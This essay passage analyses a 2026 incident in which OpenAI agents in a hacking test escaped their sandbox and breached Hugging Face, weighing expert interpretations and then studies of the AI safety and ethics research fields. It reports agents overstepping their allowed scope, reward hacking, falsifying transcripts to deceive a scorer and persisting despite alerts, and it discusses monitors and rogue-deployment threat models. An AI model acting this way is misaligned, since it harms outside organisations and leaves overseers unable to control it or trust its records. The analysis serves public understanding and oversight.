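Soares called the breach a warning shot, and Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call". Ortutay and colleagues quote Bengio as saying that more autonomous cyberattacks are likely if AI development continues on its current course. Soares and Bengio both said little about why a model would do this.

Scott Alexander did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* begins with the mitigating factors: this was a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and it might have built the sandbox badly. He then gives an argument that runs roughly like this:

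1. Early chatbots learned to predict text, which in practice meant imitating a helpful person. They did not pursue goals for long.
2. Companies wanted agents, so they added training on tasks such as coding and hacking, which rewards a model for succeeding.
3. This training makes a model inclined to finish the task in front of it, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain abilities that are useful for many tasks.
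4. Sometimes the easiest way to succeed is one that nobody intended.

Alexander therefore isn't persuaded by the objection that the model was only doing what OpenAI told it to do, since the AI in Bostrom's paperclip story was also doing what it was told.

He wrote this in July, and OpenAI's findings in August supported much of it. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and received a high score.

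The models were also too persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym exercises, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks the longer they worked on a problem.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned his own community not to claim too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reprints his objection to the claim that the breach proved alignment training doesn't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the breach couldn't show whether it works. Both his suspicion and the claim he criticised were guesses.

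### A company that skipped the basics

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed OpenAI for the incident in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said the company had trained agents to hack and collaborate, given them an impossible task, put them in an insecure environment and not monitored them. She was not surprised that they used the abilities they had. In her view, talk of scheming machines helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products sound unstoppable.

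Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and he thought the models had followed their instructions. Whether they did is hard to check. OpenAI said the test prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", but its August report left out the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. ExploitGym's instructions do call for models to use the intended flaw, and several agents wrote that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds.

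Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer who belongs to neither community, argued that the incident was unsurprising because language models often suggest odd plans, and this time an agent carried one out. He blamed OpenAI's sloppiness, citing a Financial Times report that the company had adopted more aggressive training to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident".

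Newport and Alexander agree that the breach was predictable, but draw opposite conclusions from it. Newport tells most readers not to worry, since the cause was carelessness with one kind of system. Alexander worries because companies are building more of that kind of system. Newport's reassurance depends on companies following his advice to stop running such experiments, and so far they haven't.

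Gebru had asked why nobody was going to prison. One reason is that the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable under that law when an autonomous agent breaks in.

Khlaaf compared OpenAI to a security researcher whose worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, escapes from a badly built sandbox. She said that person would be in a lot of trouble. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread much further than he expected. A jury convicted him under the same law, and he received probation rather than prison. But Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack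 Hugging Face. The comparison to a security researcher is a good reason to ask whether the law treats companies too gently, but it doesn't show that a prosecutor is ignoring an obvious crime.

### Separating the causes

A person switched off the safeguards, and the model did something nobody asked for. These two explanations are compatible. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the word "rogue", says in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that nobody ordered the models to hack Hugging Face. He still holds OpenAI responsible, because its engineers chose the training, the test and the lack of supervision.

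A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened. A contributing cause made the event more likely or more serious, but the event might have happened without it. OpenAI later ran some experiments that reduce the guesswork in deciding which causes were necessary.

| Cause | Evidence about what would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| A path from the sandbox to the internet | The agents could not have reached Hugging Face |
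| No monitoring of the models' reasoning during the test | OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Reduced safeguards | With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold |
| Training that rewarded persistence and workarounds | No direct test, but GPT-5.6 Sol played a much smaller part than the research model |
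| Exercises that may be impossible | No direct test, but the agents' discussions were mostly about exercises no model had solved |
| Security flaws at Hugging Face | The agents used them to get in |

The breach clearly required the internet connection. It probably also required the lack of monitoring, although the retrospective test favored the monitors because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the breach. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June staff received one, traced it to agents using a message board, and let the test continue.

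The case for the reduced safeguards is weaker than Cools's remark suggests. If a hundredfold drop applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would remain. Those seven might well have failed, but nobody can be sure, because single agents made several of the key discoveries.

The break-in also depended on the model's behaviour. If the agents had stopped when an exercise seemed impossible, OpenAI's mistakes would have led only to some poor test results. Comparing the two models suggests that training mattered too. Both took the tests, but according to Salvaggio, about 95% of the agents involved were running the research model. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it ran on each model or how long they had to work on a problem.

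The breach could not have happened without Hugging Face's security flaws, but few people would blame the company for them, just as few would blame a burgled family for its weak lock. Responsibility depends more on who could have foreseen the danger and prevented it. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and on 5 July the company found that its agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI resumed testing two days later, so it is responsible even if Alexander is entirely right about why the agents did it.

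Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, put the point more briefly in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, arguing that AI companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them, and that the breach demonstrated both. He was answering people on social media who had told him that the attack was a marketing stunt or that software has no intentions, and he called such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI". That's a fair complaint about those people, but not about Khlaaf, who wanted compulsory audits and an end to building such capabilities.

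### What people mean by "rogue"

Much of the public argument was about the word "rogue". OpenAI's first announcement calls the models "hyperfocused" but does not use "rogue". Journalists put "rogue" in headlines within days, and critics then objected to the word as if it were OpenAI's.

People used "rogue" in at least three ways. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. The economist Samuel Hammond reserves it for an AI that has escaped its developer's servers and is acting to avoid human control. Newport seems to take it to mean that the software is sentient or malicious, and he rejects that claim. The July breach meets Hobbhahn's definition but not Hammond's, because the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers and the company shut them down once it understood what they were doing.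 There is no good evidence of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The attempts to falsify records make the case harder to classify. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. But the transcripts they altered were the same ones a human investigator would read.

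Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, partly because language models were trained on so many stories about machines that rebel. An agent's exclamations about a "swarm" do prove little, but the investigators also had records of what the agents did. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the flags, which is hard to explain unless they were after the scorer. Someone can use that explanation to predict what the agents would do next without believing that they were conscious.

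The ethics-focused objection to "rogue" still holds, because it concerns the word's effect on readers. A headline about rogue AI leaves out the employee who looked at the alert on 27 June and the managers who decided how closely to watch the test. "Misaligned", the catastrophic-risk community's usual term, has the same drawback. A sentence such as "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring properly" names both the models and the company, and is not much longer.

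### Agreement across the two communities

Others on the catastrophic-risk side also focused on the company, as Hamza Chaudhry did in his comparison with a chemical spill. Safety experts checked OpenAI's conduct against its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities. Newton reports that they argued the models had reached the "critical" level for hacking, at which the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has set out adequate safeguards.

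Whether they had is debatable. The definition covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The agents did exploit unknown flaws without help, but Hugging Face is only one company, and its servers are not critical in the way a power grid is. OpenAI did pause some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Alexander took the pause as evidence against the marketing argument, since a publicity stunt wouldn't normally delay the product.

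Khlaaf's view is also closer to that of the catastrophic-risk community than her tone suggests. PBS asked her about a statement by Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf disagreed completely, but she said people could build AI with some "runaway and catastrophic effect", as they had built the reactor at Chernobyl, and that the cause would be negligence rather than intelligence. She recalled telling colleagues at OpenAI that if they really expected their systems to become that dangerous, they should regulate them like nuclear plants.

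Soares could accept nearly all of that. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether good engineering could prevent it. Cotra's figure doesn't help much with either question, because nobody has a scale for measuring half of a takeover, but it is useful as a sign of how alarmed a well-informed person was.

Khlaaf's criticism of the investigation itself was stronger. She said an auditor should be fully independent of the company and see everything it needs, including system logs. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had affected some of their judgement calls. Their remit excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident, so they could say much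 more about the agents than about the managers. Since some agents had faked parts of their transcripts, separate logs would have been a useful check. But Khlaaf went too far in saying that the investigators absolved OpenAI, because they had not been asked to judge it.

People disagreed about whether OpenAI should have run the test at all. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, gave the company credit for testing models with their refusals reduced, because otherwise nobody would know how dangerous they are. Newport thought the point of such tests was to climb a leaderboard, and that a person working alongside a model would improve security with less risk. But that arrangement wouldn't show what the model could do alone, which is what a government or a potential victim would most want to know. Barnes seems right that the test was valuable, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had to run it with a path to the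 internet.

### Later evidence

On 29 July, before the full chronology was public, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models had escaped because "someone left the door open". The August report supports this only in part, because it describes events that one forgotten precaution doesn't easily explain. The agents got through several previously unknown flaws, and when OpenAI repaired the damage in early July, they found another way out within days. On 19 July a different model picked up credentials that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access.

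It is less awkward for Khlaaf, because OpenAI's repairs had left the vulnerable service connected. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from that environment and, at first, cut off all outside access. OpenAI could have done so on 5 July, though this would have set back its research somewhat. By then it knew that agents had taken control of the service, although the leaders handling the response had not grasped the importance of the message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded in August that alignment had failed as much as security had.

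OpenAI says it was not checking its models' written reasoning in the tests that led to the breach, although it was already doing so in many training runs and most internal coding work. It now requires these checks whenever it tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, and by September it had disclosed four such incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

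Anthropic's cases differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had in fact connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions may simply have believed what it was told. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

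The disclosures again show both human error and model behaviour, in different proportions. They count against any explanation that depends on OpenAI being unusually careless, but they don't decide between the two communities. All four companies train models in similar ways and are racing one another, so an ethics-focused critic can point to the race and a catastrophic-risk researcher to the training, while Soares would point to both.

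In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports another subpoena from Delaware, which had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier. In November, California sued, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026).

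If California can prove that number, it would support both readings by showing that models often escape their limits and that the company kept going anyway. Senator Josh Hawley had already combined the two readings, calling the leadership's decisions "reckless" and citing warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

### Predictions, misses and changes of mind

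The catastrophic-risk community better predicted what the models would do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents at four leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them robust against determined efforts to shut them down. The breach did not quite fit that description, because OpenAI had started the test itself. But the agents operated outside its control for days, and they stopped running once people tried to stop them.

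The paperclip maximiser, the community's favourite thought experiment, was less helpful for understanding the details. It is a single machine with one goal, whereas some of OpenAI's agents called the plan unethical and left, and others risked failing their own exercises to help the group. The thought experiment also doesn't include an employee who finds out some of what the machine is doing and lets it continue. Several hours of good judgement on 27 June might have done more to prevent the breach than any advance in alignment.

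Ethics-focused writers predicted OpenAI's behavior more accurately. They expected competition to weaken precautions, and the Financial Times report suggests that it did. Margaret Mitchell's 2025 warning about autonomous agents also looks more credible after the breach. She was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face when she gave it, according to All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*.

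The idea of language models as stochastic parrots gave little reason to expect them to discover unknown flaws in two companies' systems. Salvaggio has tried to update the idea, describing the agents as a "stochastic flock" and arguing that newer training changes what a model parrots without giving it a mind. That may be true, but the updated theory no longer implies much about what a model can't do, which was the part useful for judging danger.

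Few people changed their minds in public. Newport had assumed that the swarm was a handful of programs handing out subtasks in the usual way. On 1 September, after reading the METR report, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents, but he did not change his conclusions. Alexander withdrew his guess that the unreleased model was GPT-6, but his argument did not depend on it.

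OpenAI's account changed more. In July it had presented the breach largely as evidence of how capable its models were. By August it was writing about rewards that had encouraged cheating, monitors it had not switched on and warnings it had not acted on. It had strong legal and commercial reasons to seem contrite by then, but both sets of critics could use these admissions.

Soon after the breach, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it. Alexander was delighted, though he didn't claim that the breach had caused the letter. According to Alexander, Soares thought the letter did too little and came too late.

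## Whether the pattern holds beyond these cases

The incidents from Sydney to the Hugging Face breach were all famous, and most of the people who interpreted them in public are known for strong opinions. Neither the events nor the people are a random sample, so the difference between the two communities may be larger or smaller than these cases suggest.

The press's choice of whom to quote probably makes the difference between the communities look larger than it is. Suppose every member of both communities were scored on how much they worry about AI escaping human control, and the two averages were one standard deviation apart (a standard deviation is a measure of how much members of a group differ from one another). The groups would overlap a good deal. If journalists then quoted only the most worried 5% of the catastrophic-risk community and the least worried 5% of the ethics community,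 the average gap between the people quoted would be about five times the gap between the communities. Reporters don't pick sources this mechanically, but one who wants two sides to a story has little reason to call someone in the middle.

The choice of incidents probably understates how much the two communities differ, because it includes only events that both thought worth discussing. When Tuovinen searched for deaths linked to AI, he found a biometric identity system associated with starvation among villagers who depended on welfare, an algorithm that ranked patients waiting for liver transplants, and another that set staffing levels in a chain of care homes. He warns that the role of AI is unclear in some of these cases. The ethics-focused community often discusses cases like these, but catastrophic-risk writers rarely mention them.

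Three recent studies reduce both problems by examining thousands of research papers. They show whether researchers work together, discuss each other's fields and study the same harms, but they can't show how anyone interprets an incident.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted a paper with only safety keywords as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and excluded anyone with only one paper from the network.

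By their measure, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people from the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers' ties and 68.2% for ethics researchers' ties. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the arithmetic works. For each tie between the groups, the safety figure implies 0.735/0.265, or about 2.77, ties within safety. The ethics figure implies 0.682/0.318, or about 2.14, within ethics. The overall share is then:

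(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 4.91 / 5.91 ≈ 83.1%

A tie between the groups lowers each group's own percentage but counts only once in the total. If these authors had paired up at random, about 51% of ties would have stayed within a group, so 83.1% is well above chance.

But this calculation leaves out mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51%. Neither the original paper nor the version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 explains how it counts ties to these authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out all such ties, because the three percentages would not fit together so neatly if the totals included them. The same formula also reproduces the percentages they report after removing the best-connected authors.

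If people chose co-authors without regard to these labels, about a quarter of all ties would join two pure authors, and the 83.1% would apply only to that quarter. The real share of such ties may be quite different, but the abstract's claim about "over 80% of collaborations" is too broad.

Mixed authors do not necessarily connect the two communities. Someone with ten safety papers counts as mixed if just one abstract contains an ethics keyword, so prolific authors are more likely to get the label. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed.

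Keywords also don't show what a paper argues. "Existential risk" is on the safety list and "biometric surveillance" is on the ethics list, so a paper arguing that the first distracts from the second would count as mixed. A study of whose opinions shape a chatbot's training could count as pure safety, because "human feedback" is a safety keyword. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41.3% of the papers that didn't belong, and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers afterwards, but the keywords still determined how the remaining ones were classified.

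Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they first appear. In the co-author network, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can do so, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. With randomly shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%, so most of that fragility comes from how academic networks are built. The preference for co-authors from the same side is a more reliable finding, though its size is uncertain.

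### Whether the fields discuss each other

People who never write together may still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers. Their ethics papers are the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conference, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from other researchers and organisations, including Anthropic, MIRI, Redwood Research and METR. Their safety sample therefore represents the catastrophic-risk community better than Roytburg and Miller's does, although it excludes blog posts.

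A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly the paper addresses the tensions between the fields, and on integration, which is how far it brings their concerns together. The scale has no middle value for the model to choose in unclear cases. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, so there are four possible combinations of high and low scores.

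| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 3,370 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers fall under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. But the scores don't measure intent. A paper about correcting a lending algorithm has no obvious reason to mention rogue AI, and it gets the same low scores as a paper whose author avoids the subject on purpose. Most research in any field is specialised, so this figure is poor evidence of hostility.

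Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with the other field or try to connect the two. They were also more likely to mention the other field at all (40% did, compared with 25% of ethics papers). But most of these mentions were superficial, such as a polite sentence about fairness, and don't show that the author had read any research on the subject.

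This fits the public arguments fairly well. Gebru, Bender and Khlaaf have criticised the catastrophic-risk community's ideas directly, while Soares and Alexander aimed most of their criticism of these incidents at companies and governments. Still, only six safety papers were confrontational, so the exact ratio means little.

The language model's judgement also calls for some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that it initially placed in one of the three rare categories, and 100 of the others. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.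 The earlier figures are the fairer test of the model, because persuasive reasons could raise agreement even if they were wrong.

The model may also have missed some papers that engage with the other field. If 1% of the papers it labeled disengaged do engage, that would be about 34 papers, enough to increase the three rare categories by a fifth. A random check of 100 papers labeled disengaged would find none of them about 37% of the time. Even if the true number of engaged papers were three times as high, about 86% of papers would still be disengaged, so the main result would hold.

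Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, examine the 163 papers in the rare categories for their stance on particular risks and remedies. Of its 1,254 judgements, 71% recorded endorsement, 26% recorded qualified acceptance, and only 1.4% recorded a paper contesting a risk or remedy. No person independently checked these judgements, and people are usually more polite in papers than on social media. Even so, the result supports the suspicion that the best-known critics make the two fields look further apart than they are.

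### What safety papers are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, asks whose harm safety researchers study. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. Silva used this argument to predict that safety research would leave out racism against Black people, and said in advance which results would count against the prediction.

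A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences using their titles and abstracts. A second round with stricter instructions left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

| What the abstracts show | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
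| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Silva acknowledges that this is partly a result of the study's definitions. Silva counted research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models.

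To avoid this problem, Silva also examined the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that filters for toxic text, a common safety measure, harm people who write in African American English, but still presented this as an ethics issue. The wording of these papers is better evidence for Silva's argument than the zero in the table because it doesn't depend on how the model sorted them. Silva's count of ethics papers that name Black communities is also low, although it is a lower bound.

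More surprisingly, few of these papers focused on catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling misaligned models, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Another 37% of all safety abstracts did not present their subject as a harm of any kind. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

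The 1.3% figure probably understates concern about extinction. Each paper has one main topic, and a researcher who studies a model's internals because they fear extinction may not say so in the abstract. Adding the papers on scalable oversight and on agent foundations, a theoretical programme associated with MIRI, would raise the total to 178, or about 8%, which is still a small share for a field that critics often describe as obsessed with the end of the world.

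### Safety papers and the catastrophic-risk community

The number is low mainly because the people who write AI safety papers and the catastrophic-risk community only partly overlap. A professor who makes image recognition more reliable may write safety papers for years without having any opinion about superintelligence. Soares comments on nearly every major incident, but mostly in books and interviews. Silva's sample also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the research on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears.

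Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller shows how much the definition matters. The two samples had 4,317 papers in common. Silva's model classified 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of their safety papers as safety. It put 31.0% of the safety papers under reliability and explanation and 32.1% under general machine learning. The 83.1% figure therefore largely reflects whether people who study fairness write papers with people who study robustness, and it provides little evidence about whether Gebru's colleagues work with Soares's.

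*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post, used a smaller sample that is closer to the community that comments on incidents. Its researchers started with landmark papers and used forum posts, social media and four expert reading lists to assemble a "canon" of 200 papers, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. A commenter on the post called 200 papers a narrow base and warned that the choice of what to include shapes the conclusions. That choice also shapes the conclusions of the larger studies, though their size makes it less visible.

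The studies are still relevant to incidents. Many of the experiments that both communities argue about come from safety researchers, and Silva's results help explain why an ethics-focused reader might find those experiments remote from the people AI harms. But the absence of Black communities from conference abstracts doesn't show what Mowshowitz thinks about racism. Establishing that would require a study of the forums and blogs where he and others write.

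### What incident databases count

Incident databases could help with the selection problem because they include events that no famous person discussed, although somebody still has to decide what belongs in them.

The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards seems fair to both communities. A wrongful arrest counts as an incident because the OECD includes violations of human or labour rights among the harms, along with injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A dangerous escape without victims counts as a hazard. But counting only incidents leaves out most of the evidence that worries Soares, and including hazards requires deciding which disasters are plausible, which the two communities disagree about.

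The OECD's monitor uses AI to find and classify news articles, which introduces errors. One entry, *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings*, covers a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that 700 bots had escaped an internal environment and planned a cyberattack. The monitor labelled this a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that "no harm has occurred yet". But 700 is also the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face and copied private code there, so the explanation is almost certainly wrong. The software seems to have classified the article, which was mainly about future risks, rather than the event.

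The OECD tells readers not to report the monitor's contents as official OECD views, and it labels the explanations as AI-generated. These warnings are useful, but they are lost when someone copies a total into a chart.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and Tuovinen found about 1,000 incidents there in 2025. Its definition of an incident includes near misses and alleged harm, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone has proved the allegation. Sometimes basic facts are missing, as with MJ Rathbun, whose owner and model are unknown.

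Each of these rules makes some concerns easier to see than others.

| Rule for inclusion | Concerns it favours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already happened | Ethics-focused: deaths, wrongful arrests, discrimination | Staged tests and escapes without a victim |
| Harm is plausible, or nearly happened | Catastrophic-risk: loss of control, dangerous abilities | Ordinary harm that nobody noticed |
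| There is a distinct event | Catastrophic-risk: break-ins and attacks | Low pay for data workers, gradual loss of privacy |
| A journalist or member of the public reported it | Dramatic failures at well-known companies | Harm to people who don't know that AI was involved |

Requiring a distinct event is a bigger problem for the ethics-focused community than the OECD's definitions suggest, because a database of separate events can easily miss a harm that exists only as a pattern. ProPublica discovered the racial disparity in COMPAS by comparing the records of thousands of defendants. A wrong prediction about one person looks like an ordinary mistake, so no single defendant could have reported the disparity.

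The totals can't show which harms are most common, either. Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, but in many of them it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. A substantial share of the other robots in the databases had no AI controlling them. Car crashes also happen in public and police investigate them, whereas someone who wrongly loses a welfare payment may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

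### What is missing from research on news coverage

Most people learn about AI incidents from the news, so it would help to know which interpretations journalists favour. Researchers can measure this with content analysis, asking the same questions about each article in a large set and counting the answers.

Two well-known studies of this kind predate ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined coverage in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Journalists mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks and often built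 articles around particular events.

That habit may affect whom readers blame. In experiments that the political scientist Shanto Iyengar described in 1991, Americans who saw television reports about one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty. Those who saw reports about general economic conditions were more likely to blame society. If AI stories work similarly, a report about one "rogue" model could draw attention away from the industry that produced it, as ethics-focused critics fear. But poverty is a very different subject, so Iyengar's experiments can't show that this happens with AI.

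No content analysis appears to have compared how the two communities interpret the same incidents. The evidence that they interpret them differently still comes from individual cases, and the studies of papers offer only indirect support.

A better test would be fairly simple but laborious. Researchers could draw incidents at random from several databases, and list members of each community before reading anything they had written. Coders who didn't know the writers' names or employers would then answer Entman's four questions for each post or article. They would also have to record when members said nothing about an incident, since ignoring it is a kind of judgement. If ordinary members of the two communities gave more similar answers than Soares and Gebru do, relying on famous commentators would have exaggerated the divide. Relying on famous cases would have hidden much of the divide if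 one community had nothing to say about most of the incidents.

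## What a combined analysis would look like

Entman's four questions help compare what people say about an incident, but investigating one requires different questions, most of which the two traditions already ask. Ethics-focused researchers usually ask who chose the conditions, who was harmed and could object, and what remedy exists now. Catastrophic-risk researchers ask what the system did that nobody asked for, and whether a more capable system would do worse. Both groups ask who could have stopped the incident, though they tend to have different people in mind.

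The table lists answers to these questions for Adam Raine's death, for the Pentagon dispute together with the Minab strike, and for the July 2026 breach. The answers about Adam's death are based partly on his parents' allegations.

| Question | Adam Raine and ChatGPT | Pentagon dispute and Minab | July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the conditions? | OpenAI, which trained and released GPT-4o | The Pentagon and Anthropic, by contract; commanders set the pace | OpenAI, which reduced the safeguards and ran the test |
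| What did the system do that nobody asked for? | Allegedly helped a boy plan his suicide | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Escaped its test and attacked another company |
| Who was harmed, and who could object? | Adam; his parents learned of the chats too late | Pupils in Minab, who had no say, though Claude's part is unknown | Hugging Face, which could detect and stop the attack |
| Would a more capable system do worse? | Not necessarily: GPT-5 gave fewer bad answers | Perhaps fewer mistakes per target, but more targets and easier surveillance | Probably, if developers train and test it the same way |
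| Who could have stopped it? | OpenAI, whose software had flagged his messages | Whoever kept the target records, and the officers who approved the strike | The staff who traced the alert on 27 June |
| What remedy exists now? | A lawsuit, parental controls and a state law | Court rulings for Anthropic, nothing comparable for the families | State lawsuits and investigations, and OpenAI's own new rules |

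The Pentagon column shows most clearly why neither set of questions is enough on its own. Claude did nothing unusual, so a researcher who studied only surprising behaviour would have had nothing to investigate. The ethics-focused community asked about people with no part in the contract, such as foreigners under surveillance and children near a target, while catastrophic-risk writers did more to explain what a government can do to a developer that refuses its demands.

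KQED summed up the unrequested behaviour in July by saying that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but "They were not told to leave the building". Soares, Bengio and Alexander answered the question about more capable systems. Khlaaf gave a convincing account of OpenAI's negligence, but it didn't show whether the next model would be harder to contain. Soares was also the one who asked the question about more capable systems after Adam's death, and the answer so far is less gloomy than he expected.

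Neither community answered the capability question very well in the Pentagon case. As models improve, Khlaaf's argument against decision support gets weaker, because it depends on their being unreliable, while Davidson's fear of a government that no longer needs people's cooperation gets stronger. Someone who read only Khlaaf might therefore expect better models to solve the problem, which is probably not the conclusion she would want them to draw.

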